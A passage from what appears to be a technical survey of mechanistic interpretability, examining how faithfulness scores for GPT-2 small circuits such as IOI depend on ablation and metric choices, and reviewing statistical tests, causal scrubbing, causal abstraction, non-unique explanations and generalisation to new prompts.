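Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing first, to get a percentage for each prompt, and then averaging the percentages. This gave substantially higher scores. An invented example with two prompts shows why:

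| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average, then divide | 3.25 | 3 | 92% |
| Divide, then average | – | – | 188% |

The circuit is off by 1.5 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second. The smaller error becomes the larger percentage because it is divided by 0.5, the model's logit difference on the second prompt. If the model's logit difference were 0.02 and the circuit's were 2, the score for that prompt would be 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores above that.

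Their post calls the average of the percentages the more natural metric, but prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate it. Averaging before computing the percentage is steadier, but a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can then score 100%. Reporting the average absolute error per prompt, in logits, would avoid both problems.

Overshooting and undershooting do seem to cancel in the average for IOI. Even with the original test, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few prompts scored close to 100%. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's average logit difference much better than it reproduces the model's output on a typical sentence.

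Extreme percentages could still be an artefact of dividing by small numbers, so it helps to use a measure that avoids that division. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) used KL divergence to find the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts on which a circuit did worst. For the IOI circuit, the divergence on the worst pairs was more than five standard deviations above the mean. The greater-than circuit's maximum was much lower and closer to its mean. Miller and colleagues recommend checking both the average and the worst case.

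### What counts as zero

A percentage also depends on what 0% represents. On Wang and colleagues' scale, 0% means no preference between the names, while in the rescaled scores of Hanna and colleagues and *MIB*, it means the performance of the corrupted or fully ablated model.

The choice matters most when the corrupted prompt calls for a specific wrong answer. In Hanna and colleagues' task of naming the country that a capital belongs to, the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. GPT-2 small's logit difference was 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. Suppose that a circuit favours neither country, so that its logit difference is 0. Simple division gives 0%, but the rescaled score is

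(0 − (−6.72)) / (6.12 − (−6.72)) = 52%

Both figures are valid. The second counts how well the circuit counteracts the corrupted activations, which would otherwise make the model name the wrong country. In their version of IOI, where a third name replaces the second "John", the corrupted logit difference was 0.03, so the two scales are almost the same.

### How the ablation helps to define the task

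Miller and colleagues argue that only some of the choices between these methods have one correct answer. For the rest, the task the circuit must perform depends on the ablation used.

Their clearest example is a model whose workings they knew exactly. They made it with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each, and the first head and the last MLP do nothing.

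One edge runs straight from the input to the second head, 1.0. The head uses this edge only to find out the position of each token. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- With zero ablation, the information about position disappears and the output is wrong, so the circuit needs the edge.
- With resample ablation, the value comes from another string, where the first token is still first and the second is still second. The information about position is the same as before, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

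Both answers are correct. The first circuit is right if the task includes working out the positions, and the second is right if the task is to count the x's with the positions given.

The same applies to GPT-2 small, where activations averaged over three-name prompts already carry the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that predicts a name. A reader of their post pointed out that averages over ordinary web text should work just as well, and they agreed.

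The choice of corrupted prompt matters in the same way. *MIB* observes that if the prompt replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over that random name.

Replacement values can also push the model towards an answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything with mean values, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values carried the name of the wrong sport.

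However, mean ablation can lower a circuit's score more than other types of ablation do. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from corrupted prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation in several newer models. With mean ablation, two of these circuits had an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still had 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the type of ablation as the share of ablated edges grows. If so, the scores of the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to interpret, depend most on the type of ablation.

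### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that an ablation can do, which they call deletion and spoofing. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output from a prompt about Alice deletes the information that the answer is "Mary" (deletion) and inserts the false information that the answer is "Alice" (spoofing). Li and Janson argue that only deletion shows how much the component matters.

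To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(M(x), M(x with the component set to a))

Here D measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the full model's, and the average is over prompts x from the task. They find a* by gradient descent and use the same a* for every prompt, so it contains no information about which name is right in a particular sentence.

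"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measured the damage from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 18% as much as substituting values from an unrelated IOI prompt, but 89% as much as substituting values from a matched three-name prompt. This suggests that most of the damage from zero ablation doesn't come from losing information, and that a well-matched corrupted prompt avoids most of this extra damage.

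The choice also changes the verdict on the handmade circuits. Li and Janson compared these with the best circuits they could find by a learned mask:

| Replacement value | Best circuit's error on IOI | Best circuit's error on greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 29% below the handmade circuit's, at the same size | 42% below, at the same size |
| Mean, unrelated prompt or matched corrupted prompt | 84–85% below, with fewer edges | 70–84% below, with fewer edges |

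The circuits found by hand look reasonably close to the best possible for their size when scored with optimal constants, but poor when scored with the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual work should have found the important parts.

That argument depends on the handmade circuits being good, which a faithfulness test is supposed to establish. The constants are also trained to bring the circuit's predictions closer to the model's, so they can supply anything the prompts have in common, and a low error under them is a best case. Optimal ablation is well suited to testing whether a small circuit can carry the information that varies between prompts, but less suited to testing whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself.

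### Overlap with a reference circuit

Hanna and colleagues' tests of EAP showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a published one and still be unfaithful. Results also depend on the type of ablation, so a published circuit found with one type may not be a suitable reference for a search that uses another.

This happened with the compiled models. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and their colleagues took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but their search methods used or approximated resample ablation. ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient-based method therefore all appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead took the edges needed under resample ablation as the correct answer, and adapted the last two methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

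Overlap with a reference circuit might still help measure completeness. If the reference contained everything the model uses, the share of it that a new circuit recovered would show how much was missing. Hanna and colleagues consider this possibility but warn that handmade circuits may be unreliable. The IOI circuit, for example, leaves out the MLPs and fails the greedy completeness test. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, so that missing an important edge lowers the score more than missing a minor one. Researchers would then need to publish an importance score for every edge.

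*MIB* uses overlap only where the correct circuit is known, in a model trained to implement a specified IOI circuit. It reports the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A version of EAP-IG that blends activations did best, at 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for randomly assigned scores, although it reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI better than any other method. A method that matches one model's output well may therefore fail to find a known circuit elsewhere, though this comparison is across two different models.

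Overlap with the published IOI heads is still useful for checking software. Seth and colleagues use it to confirm that their implementations of six search methods find sensible components. A sharp disagreement with these 26 well-studied heads may point to a bug, though a close match doesn't prove that the circuit works.

### What to report with a score

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation method to the claim being tested. A circuit defined by edges needs edge ablation, and a circuit defined at particular token positions needs ablation that treats those positions separately. When no choice is clearly right, they ask researchers to describe the procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. It also helps to repeat the main result with a second type of ablation, as Li and Subramani did when they reran their zero-ablation experiments with mean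 ablation.

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the report states:

- **The circuit:** whether it consists of nodes or edges, which token positions it covers, and which parts of the model, such as the MLPs, the experimenter never ablated.
- **The intervention:** whether the run started from a clean or a corrupted prompt, and whether the experimenter replaced the circuit or everything else.
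- **The replacement values:** their type, the prompts they came from and, for a mean, the number of prompts.
- **The metric:** what 0% and 100% mean, and whether averaging came before or after division.
- **The spread:** the range across single prompts, the worst cases and separate results for each type of prompt, such as the two name orders in IOI.
- **The other criteria:** which definitions of completeness and minimality the experimenter used, and how thoroughly they searched for sets of heads that break the match.

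## Testing whether the circuit is the model's mechanism

A faithful circuit gives nearly the same output as the model, but two systems can match like this and still work differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* gives a small example of two networks, one in which four noisy units all read one another and one in which each unit copies the one before it in a chain. At a chosen delay, both networks have the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output tests can tell them apart. But recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

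Researchers score a circuit after overwriting most of the model, so the circuit may reach the right answer by a route that the intact model hardly uses. Before calling it the model's mechanism, they need to check that its parts matter more than other parts would, and that each part does the job the explanation gives it. They also need to check whether a conflicting explanation would pass the same tests.

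### Three strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) identified properties that a perfect circuit would have and designed statistical tests for them. They tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, circuits for induction and docstring completion in smaller transformers, and two tiny models that Tracr had compiled from known programs.

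The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt, using the logit difference for IOI and the probability difference for greater-than. A circuit equivalent to the model should score higher than the model on about half the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit scored higher on 24% of prompts and the greater-than circuit on 7%.

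This test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored a thousandth of a logit too low on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The IOI result seems to conflict with that of Miller and colleagues, who also ablated edges but found that the circuit usually scored higher than the model. This may be because Shi and colleagues didn't separate token positions and took replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages.

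The independence test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, these scores would be unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with a statistic that can detect both linear and nonlinear patterns, and compared its value with those they got after shuffling the scores. For both GPT-2 circuits, the relationship was stronger than chance would explain (p = 0.01 for IOI and below 0.001 for greater-than).

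This suggests that the rest of the model still has some relevant information, but not necessarily a second mechanism for the task. For example, GPT-2 small's bias towards "John" could raise the scores of both the intact model and the rest of the model whenever "John" is the right answer.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of an edge e in a circuit C is

δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

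To decide how large an effect removing an edge should have, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change. They drew 10,000 such edges for each GPT-2 circuit. Removing an edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect than removing at least 90% of these random edges. The edge counts as unnecessary if there is good statistical evidence that it falls below this threshold. The circuit fails the test if even one edge is unnecessary, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

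| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which it beats the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Fails (24%) | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails (7%) | Fails | Fails |
| Docstring | Fails (10%) | Fails | Passes in the main text, fails in the appendix |
| Induction | Fails (3%) | Passes | Passes |
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the two GPT-2 circuits, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. The greater-than result is unsurprising, since ACDC had already found a much smaller circuit inside the published one. In IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they connect with heads that make the right answer less likely.

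Failing a strict test is weak evidence against a circuit. No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and with enough prompts, the equivalence and independence tests will detect even a small imperfection. Passing either of those two can also mislead, because a circuit passes when the data show no clear difference, which could mean only that there were too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

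### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score is easier to judge when compared with the scores of random circuits. For their sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits of each size by following random paths from the input to the logits until they had a set number of edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

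The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit with 90% of the edges still lacks a tenth of them. Suppose a task needs 68 particular edges, as many as there are in the greater-than circuit that ACDC found, and a random circuit includes each one with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it includes all 68 is 0.9^68, or less than one in a thousand, so nearly every random circuit of this size will lack an edge the task needs. The result does show that the published circuits contain most of the edges that matter, and that their scores aren't due to luck.

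The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of edges of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random sets came from the rest of the model. When the sets came from the whole model, only the docstring circuit failed.

When Shi and colleagues ran this test with replacement values from corrupted prompts, removing every edge in the model did, oddly, less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes values from two different prompts. This mixing can reverse the model's answer, as it did when Hanna and colleagues corrupted only the greater-than circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't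 be judged only by the damage from removing it.

A circuit can also beat random sets without being specific to its task. In newer models, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's heads and MLPs did more harm than removing a random set of the same size. But removing them also harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Another task's circuit is therefore a useful second control. Similar tasks can be expected to share some components, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that GPT-2 small uses shared subgraphs to continue different kinds of sequence.

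### Three heads that switch the answer

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads, but *The price of knowing how a network computes* found that three are enough to switch GPT-2 small's answer. The experiment uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching between two prompts that call for different answers:

1. Take a base prompt and a donor prompt that are identical except for which of the two names is repeated.
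2. Run the model on the donor prompt and store the heads' outputs at the last position.
3. Run it on the base prompt, but give a chosen set of heads their stored outputs at that position.
4. Count a success if the model now prefers the donor prompt's answer.

The researchers used 2,048 pairs of prompts to test all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, as well as each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of those heads. The best single head succeeded on 7% of the prompt pairs, the best two heads on 47%, the best three on 90.5% and the best four on 98.2%. The best three were 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-inhibition heads.

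The three heads show where the information that decides between the names passes through at the last position, while the 26-head circuit is meant to include every head involved in producing and using that information. In the three-head experiment, the other 141 heads and all the MLPs keep running. The duplicate-token and induction heads detected the repeated name in the donor run, and the three stored outputs carry the result. The name movers then use those outputs to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues' circuit has to do all of this while averages replace the other heads' outputs.

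The researchers repeated the experiment on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which a Stanford group had trained with different random seeds. In each of these, exactly one pair of heads was enough:

| Model | Accuracy on IOI | Smallest set above 90% | Success rate | Median number of interventions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
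| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 656 |

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 8.6 in one model may not correspond to head 8.6 in another. Layers are easier to compare, and every set includes at least one head from layer 8. Unlike GPT-2 small, the retrained models were trained on an open reproduction of its training data and scale their attention scores differently in each layer. Either difference might explain why they need two heads and GPT-2 small needs three.

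These counts also depend on the 90% threshold, which GPT-2 small's three heads only just pass. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four of the 14 candidates, and two of the retrained models need three heads instead of two. The count can also change during training while the behaviour stays the same. Over the last 200,000 training steps of the model with seed 21, the best pair's success rate fell from 95.8% to 93.7%, then rose to 96.3%. At a 95% threshold, the circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and then returned to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

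The variation was wider across ten training runs of Pythia-160M, which also has 144 heads. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the tenth run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. All ten models chose the right name on 91–99% of prompts, so a description of the circuit in one trained model may not apply to another with the same design and training data and similar accuracy.

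### How many prompts a claim needs

The claim that at most three heads are enough covers every prompt the task could produce, but an experimenter can test only some of them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* introduces certificates for such claims, which are rules for deciding, as results come in, when there is enough evidence to assert the claim. A certificate limits the probability of asserting a false claim to a chosen level α, here 5%, however long the experiment runs.

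The cost depends on how close the claim is to being false. If the best set of heads succeeds at rate μ and the threshold is τ, the average number of interventions needed is at least

log(1/α) / D, where D = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

For GPT-2 small, μ is 0.9053 before rounding and τ is 0.9, which gives about 19,000 interventions. For seed 81, μ is 0.975, which gives about 70. The medians in the table are several times higher, partly because the procedure has to find the successful set among 470 candidates for GPT-2 small and 106 for each of the others. Near the threshold, halving the gap between μ and τ roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to certify the claim.

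The more common approach is to test every candidate on a fixed batch of prompts and report any set that scores above the threshold. The researchers tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The test accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. On 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect a half-point difference. Testing hundreds of sets makes errors more likely, because the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance. The certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials on the six models.

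These error rates apply to claims that are nearly true, and many circuit results aren't so close to a threshold. For IOI, "exactly three heads" is a much more fragile claim than "the S-inhibition heads carry most of the information about which name to choose". A certificate also covers only the success rate, not what the heads are doing.

### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness test doesn't check researchers' explanation of what each part of a circuit does. The heads in the circuit run on the real prompt, so the score would be the same even if researchers had misunderstood every head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test the explanation along with the circuit.

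The researcher writes the explanation as a second, simpler computational graph and states which component of the model corresponds to each node. In Redwood Research's example, the input is three numbers. According to the explanation, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, component B whether the second is, and component D whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C don't matter.

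If that is right, certain replacements should not change the model's behaviour. On the input (5, 6, 7), one could replace the output of A or D with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. One could also replace C's output with its output on any input, and change the second and third numbers that A receives.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible in the same run:

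1. Pick an input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and has a role in the explanation, pick a random input on which that component should mean the same thing.
3. For the components that have no role, pick any input at random and use their outputs on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component with a role, working back to the input, and then compute the output from all these pieces.
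5. Average the performance over many such runs and compare it with the untouched model's.

The final output may combine activations from many different inputs. If the model still performs well, it must be using the information the explanation describes and little else. Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and to induction in a two-layer model.

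One of Wang and colleagues' experiments on IOI amounts to a single step of causal scrubbing. If the S-inhibition heads represented only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that has different names in the same order should not reduce the logit difference. In the experiment, the logit difference fell by nearly a third because the replacement also removed the token signal, so an explanation based on position alone is incomplete.

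Vague explanations pass this test too easily. If an explanation treats the whole model as one node that represents the right answer, there is nothing inside it to replace, and the score will be perfect. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad explanation and making it more specific while tracking the score. A good score is stronger evidence when the explanation is more specific.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the method also can't rule out every wrong explanation. It checks which inputs a component treats as equivalent, but not how the component encodes them. For example, it can't distinguish a component that is active when the first number is above 3 from one that is active when it isn't, because both permit the same replacements.

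### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of what happens inside a network. Its basic requirement is that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger (2025) uses the theory as a common language for activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing, among other methods.

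For IOI, the algorithm might find the position of the repeated name, then output the name at the other position. The experimenter runs both the algorithm and GPT-2 small on a base prompt. They set the position in the algorithm to its value for a donor prompt, and replace the outputs of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads with those from the same donor prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

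In all six of Wang and colleagues' donor conditions, GPT-2 small on average preferred the name that this position-only algorithm would choose. But when they reversed the token signal and left position alone, the logit difference changed by about 2, so the algorithm doesn't fully account for the size of the preference. An experimenter who reports only which name the model prefers could overlook the token signal entirely.

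A variable may correspond to a direction that combines many neurons rather than to a particular head or neuron. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such directions, but the researcher still has to choose the algorithm to test. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, someone who tests the wrong hypotheses may miss the model's actual structure.

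### Several explanations for one network

The opposite problem is that too many hypotheses may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this with networks small enough to test every possibility. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then answer 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so only one of them can correctly describe what a given neuron represents.

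Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork of a tiny network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per subnetwork, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

Next they started from the algorithm, taking two candidates for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. So causal abstraction, as researchers usually test it, doesn't guarantee a single answer either.

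Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. They found fewer when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. GPT-2 small is far larger than these networks but has also learned far more tasks, so the first trend would give it more explanations and the second would give it fewer.

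Some of the 85 circuits may differ only trivially, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit creates another one. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many different circuits can fit them all. A language task with thousands of prompts and a measure as fine as the logit difference should rule out many more. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

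*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect several circuits with little overlap to be faithful to the same task in a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so there are 2^32,491 possible subsets. If each edge adds roughly its own separate contribution to the output, many very different subsets will have contributions that add up to almost the same total. Small differences in the total won't change the prediction if the right answer leads by a comfortable margin. The paper proves that this can happen under such conditions.

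The proof assumes that contributions add up in a nearly linear way, which is doubtful when an experimenter ablates most of the model, as the backup heads in IOI show. The proof also shows only that such circuits exist, not that a search would find them. In practice, Edge Pruning's circuits from different random starts shared 50–70% of their edges, so they overlapped substantially but were far from identical.

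Two different faithful circuits may both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that models sometimes run several algorithms for the same task side by side, or several imperfect copies of one algorithm. GPT-2 small's name movers and backup name movers are a mild example. If the model really has two routes, researchers should report both, and the completeness test can help reveal the second. The harder case is a circuit that works only because the ablation has put the model into an unusual state.

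Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to predict the model's errors or change its behaviour may be content with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Saying "this is how GPT-2 small does the task" is a stronger claim and needs stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving a component out, and testing it in several ways.

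### Cores that different models share

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, responds to non-uniqueness by looking for what independently trained models have in common. Schiffman looks for a core, a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the information for a task, and ignores heads and edges.

To find a core, Schiffman records the activations at one layer and position over many prompts and calculates how sensitive the answer is to each direction. The core consists of the directions along which the activations vary a lot and the answer is sensitive to that variation. It is sufficient if the model still does the task when only those directions remain, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to near chance.

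In a first test, three small transformers learned to predict the same random process from different starting weights. Their weights were almost unrelated, and their three-dimensional cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Yet the cores held nearly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99 after alignment, and a linear map fitted inside each core recovered the dynamics of the process. Comparing weights or neurons would have missed this similarity.

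Schiffman then studied IOI in six models: the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families with up to 32 billion parameters. A core at the last position was sufficient for the behaviour and could be used to reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman therefore looked for a pair of cores, one at the second occurrence of the subject (S2) and one at the last position.

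The results use a score called AUC, which is 1 when the model always ranks the names correctly, 0.5 at chance and 0 when it always ranks them the wrong way round. These are the ranges over the six models, on sentences and names that Schiffman hadn't used to find the cores:

| Intervention | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at those positions | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core alone | Below 0.07 |
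| Remove both cores | 0.53–0.69 |

The pairs of cores in these tests had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model. Smaller pairs, with 6 to 51 dimensions, were enough to do the task and to reverse the answer, but removing them didn't bring performance down to chance. As with heads, a model can do the task with fewer parts than one has to remove to stop it.

A linear map from the core at S2 to the core at the last position also transferred between models. When Schiffman replaced the S2 core's contents with those from a prompt with the other name repeated, a model's own map explained an average of 77% of the resulting change at the last position. After the two models' activations were aligned, another model's map explained 60%. With a shuffled alignment it explained nothing, so the match isn't a by-product of the fitting procedure.

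These findings fit the IOI circuit well. In GPT-2 small, only attention heads can carry information from S2 to the last position, so some set of heads must implement the map. The cores were at 25–50% and 72–88% of the models' depth, which would be around layers 3–6 and 9–11 in a 12-layer model. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, lie between them and read from S2. Wang and colleagues' path patching and the exhaustive search over heads identified the same heads, which makes this the best-supported step in the circuit. The three studies aren't fully independent, though, because they used similar sentences and the circuit was already known when Schiffman chose the two positions.

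Cores only partly solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. They show that different models pass similar information between the same points, but many arrangements of heads could produce the same map, and the cores don't reveal which one GPT-2 small uses. A successful intervention on a direction also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about this, in which critics argued that such interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary use. Schiffman accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to describe a mechanism fully, and that finding a core still requires a precise hypothesis about one behaviour.

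## Whether a circuit holds on other prompts

Nearly all the evidence for the IOI circuit comes from one kind of sentence, in which only the wrong name appears twice. GPT-2 small can find the recipient in many other sentences. If the circuit describes how the model does this, it should still reproduce the model's output when the wording changes, including its mistakes.

### Repeating the right name

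Wang and colleagues had added a second mention of the indirect object, but ran only the full model on those prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit too, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one set of prompts, they put "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and John's gift. In another, they also added "Mary sat on a bench". The right answer is still "Mary", which the three-step procedure can't produce because it discards every repeated name.

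These are the average logit differences for 200 prompts of each kind, with the share of the full model's logit difference in brackets. The extended circuits include edges that Nainani and colleagues added afterwards to match the model more closely.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
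| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The extra mentions cut the model's preference for "Mary" by almost two-thirds but hardly change the published circuit's preference, so the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Someone who checked only whether the circuit got the right answer would miss this difference and conclude that the circuit generalises perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues attribute this success to how researchers run the circuit. Its definition includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at certain positions, chiefly S2, the second "John". Elsewhere, including at the second "Mary", researchers replace those heads' outputs with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so they steer the name movers to "Mary". In effect, the researchers have identified the wrong answer for the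 circuit by choosing those positions. This does no harm on ordinary IOI prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name.

The paper calls this S2 Hacking and treats it as a by-product of the test, because the full model doesn't do this. The attention patterns support that explanation. Heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6 treat the two repeated names about equally in the full model but favour "John" in the circuit, head 8.6 by more than two to one.

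To find out what the model does instead, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths that lead from the later mentions of "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added 10 edges to the circuit's 110 for the prompts with two mentions, and 20 for those with three. The new edges make the circuit worse at the task, so its performance is closer to the model's. Path patching over every head identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads as before.

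The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the extended circuits reuse all 26 heads. The evidence is good for the name movers and S-inhibition heads. The 100% reuse is less informative, because the extended circuits were built by only adding edges to the published one, so no head could drop out. They also recover less of the model's logit difference than the original circuit does on ordinary prompts. The same heads seem to be involved on the new prompts, but they don't carry out the proposed three-step procedure.

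It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the opening clause. Head 2.2 may be the reason, since it attends mainly to whichever name came first. The other previous-token head, 4.11, attends to both about equally. This evidence comes mostly from attention patterns, and the paper leaves a fuller study for later.

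### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object to the assumption that the model handles every prompt in a set in the same way. A method such as EAP-IG relies on this assumption when it scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores and returns one circuit, and no later step checks it.

To show what can go wrong, they mixed two tasks on purpose. One was IOI, and the other was sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model has to supply the next one. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges, or about 1,600. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the model with everything ablated:

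| Prompts used in the search | Score on IOI | Score on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit made for it. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 39% appear only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither. Exact patching of every edge, with 200 prompts, gave a similar result. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequences, compared with 0.82 and 0.56 for the dedicated circuits.

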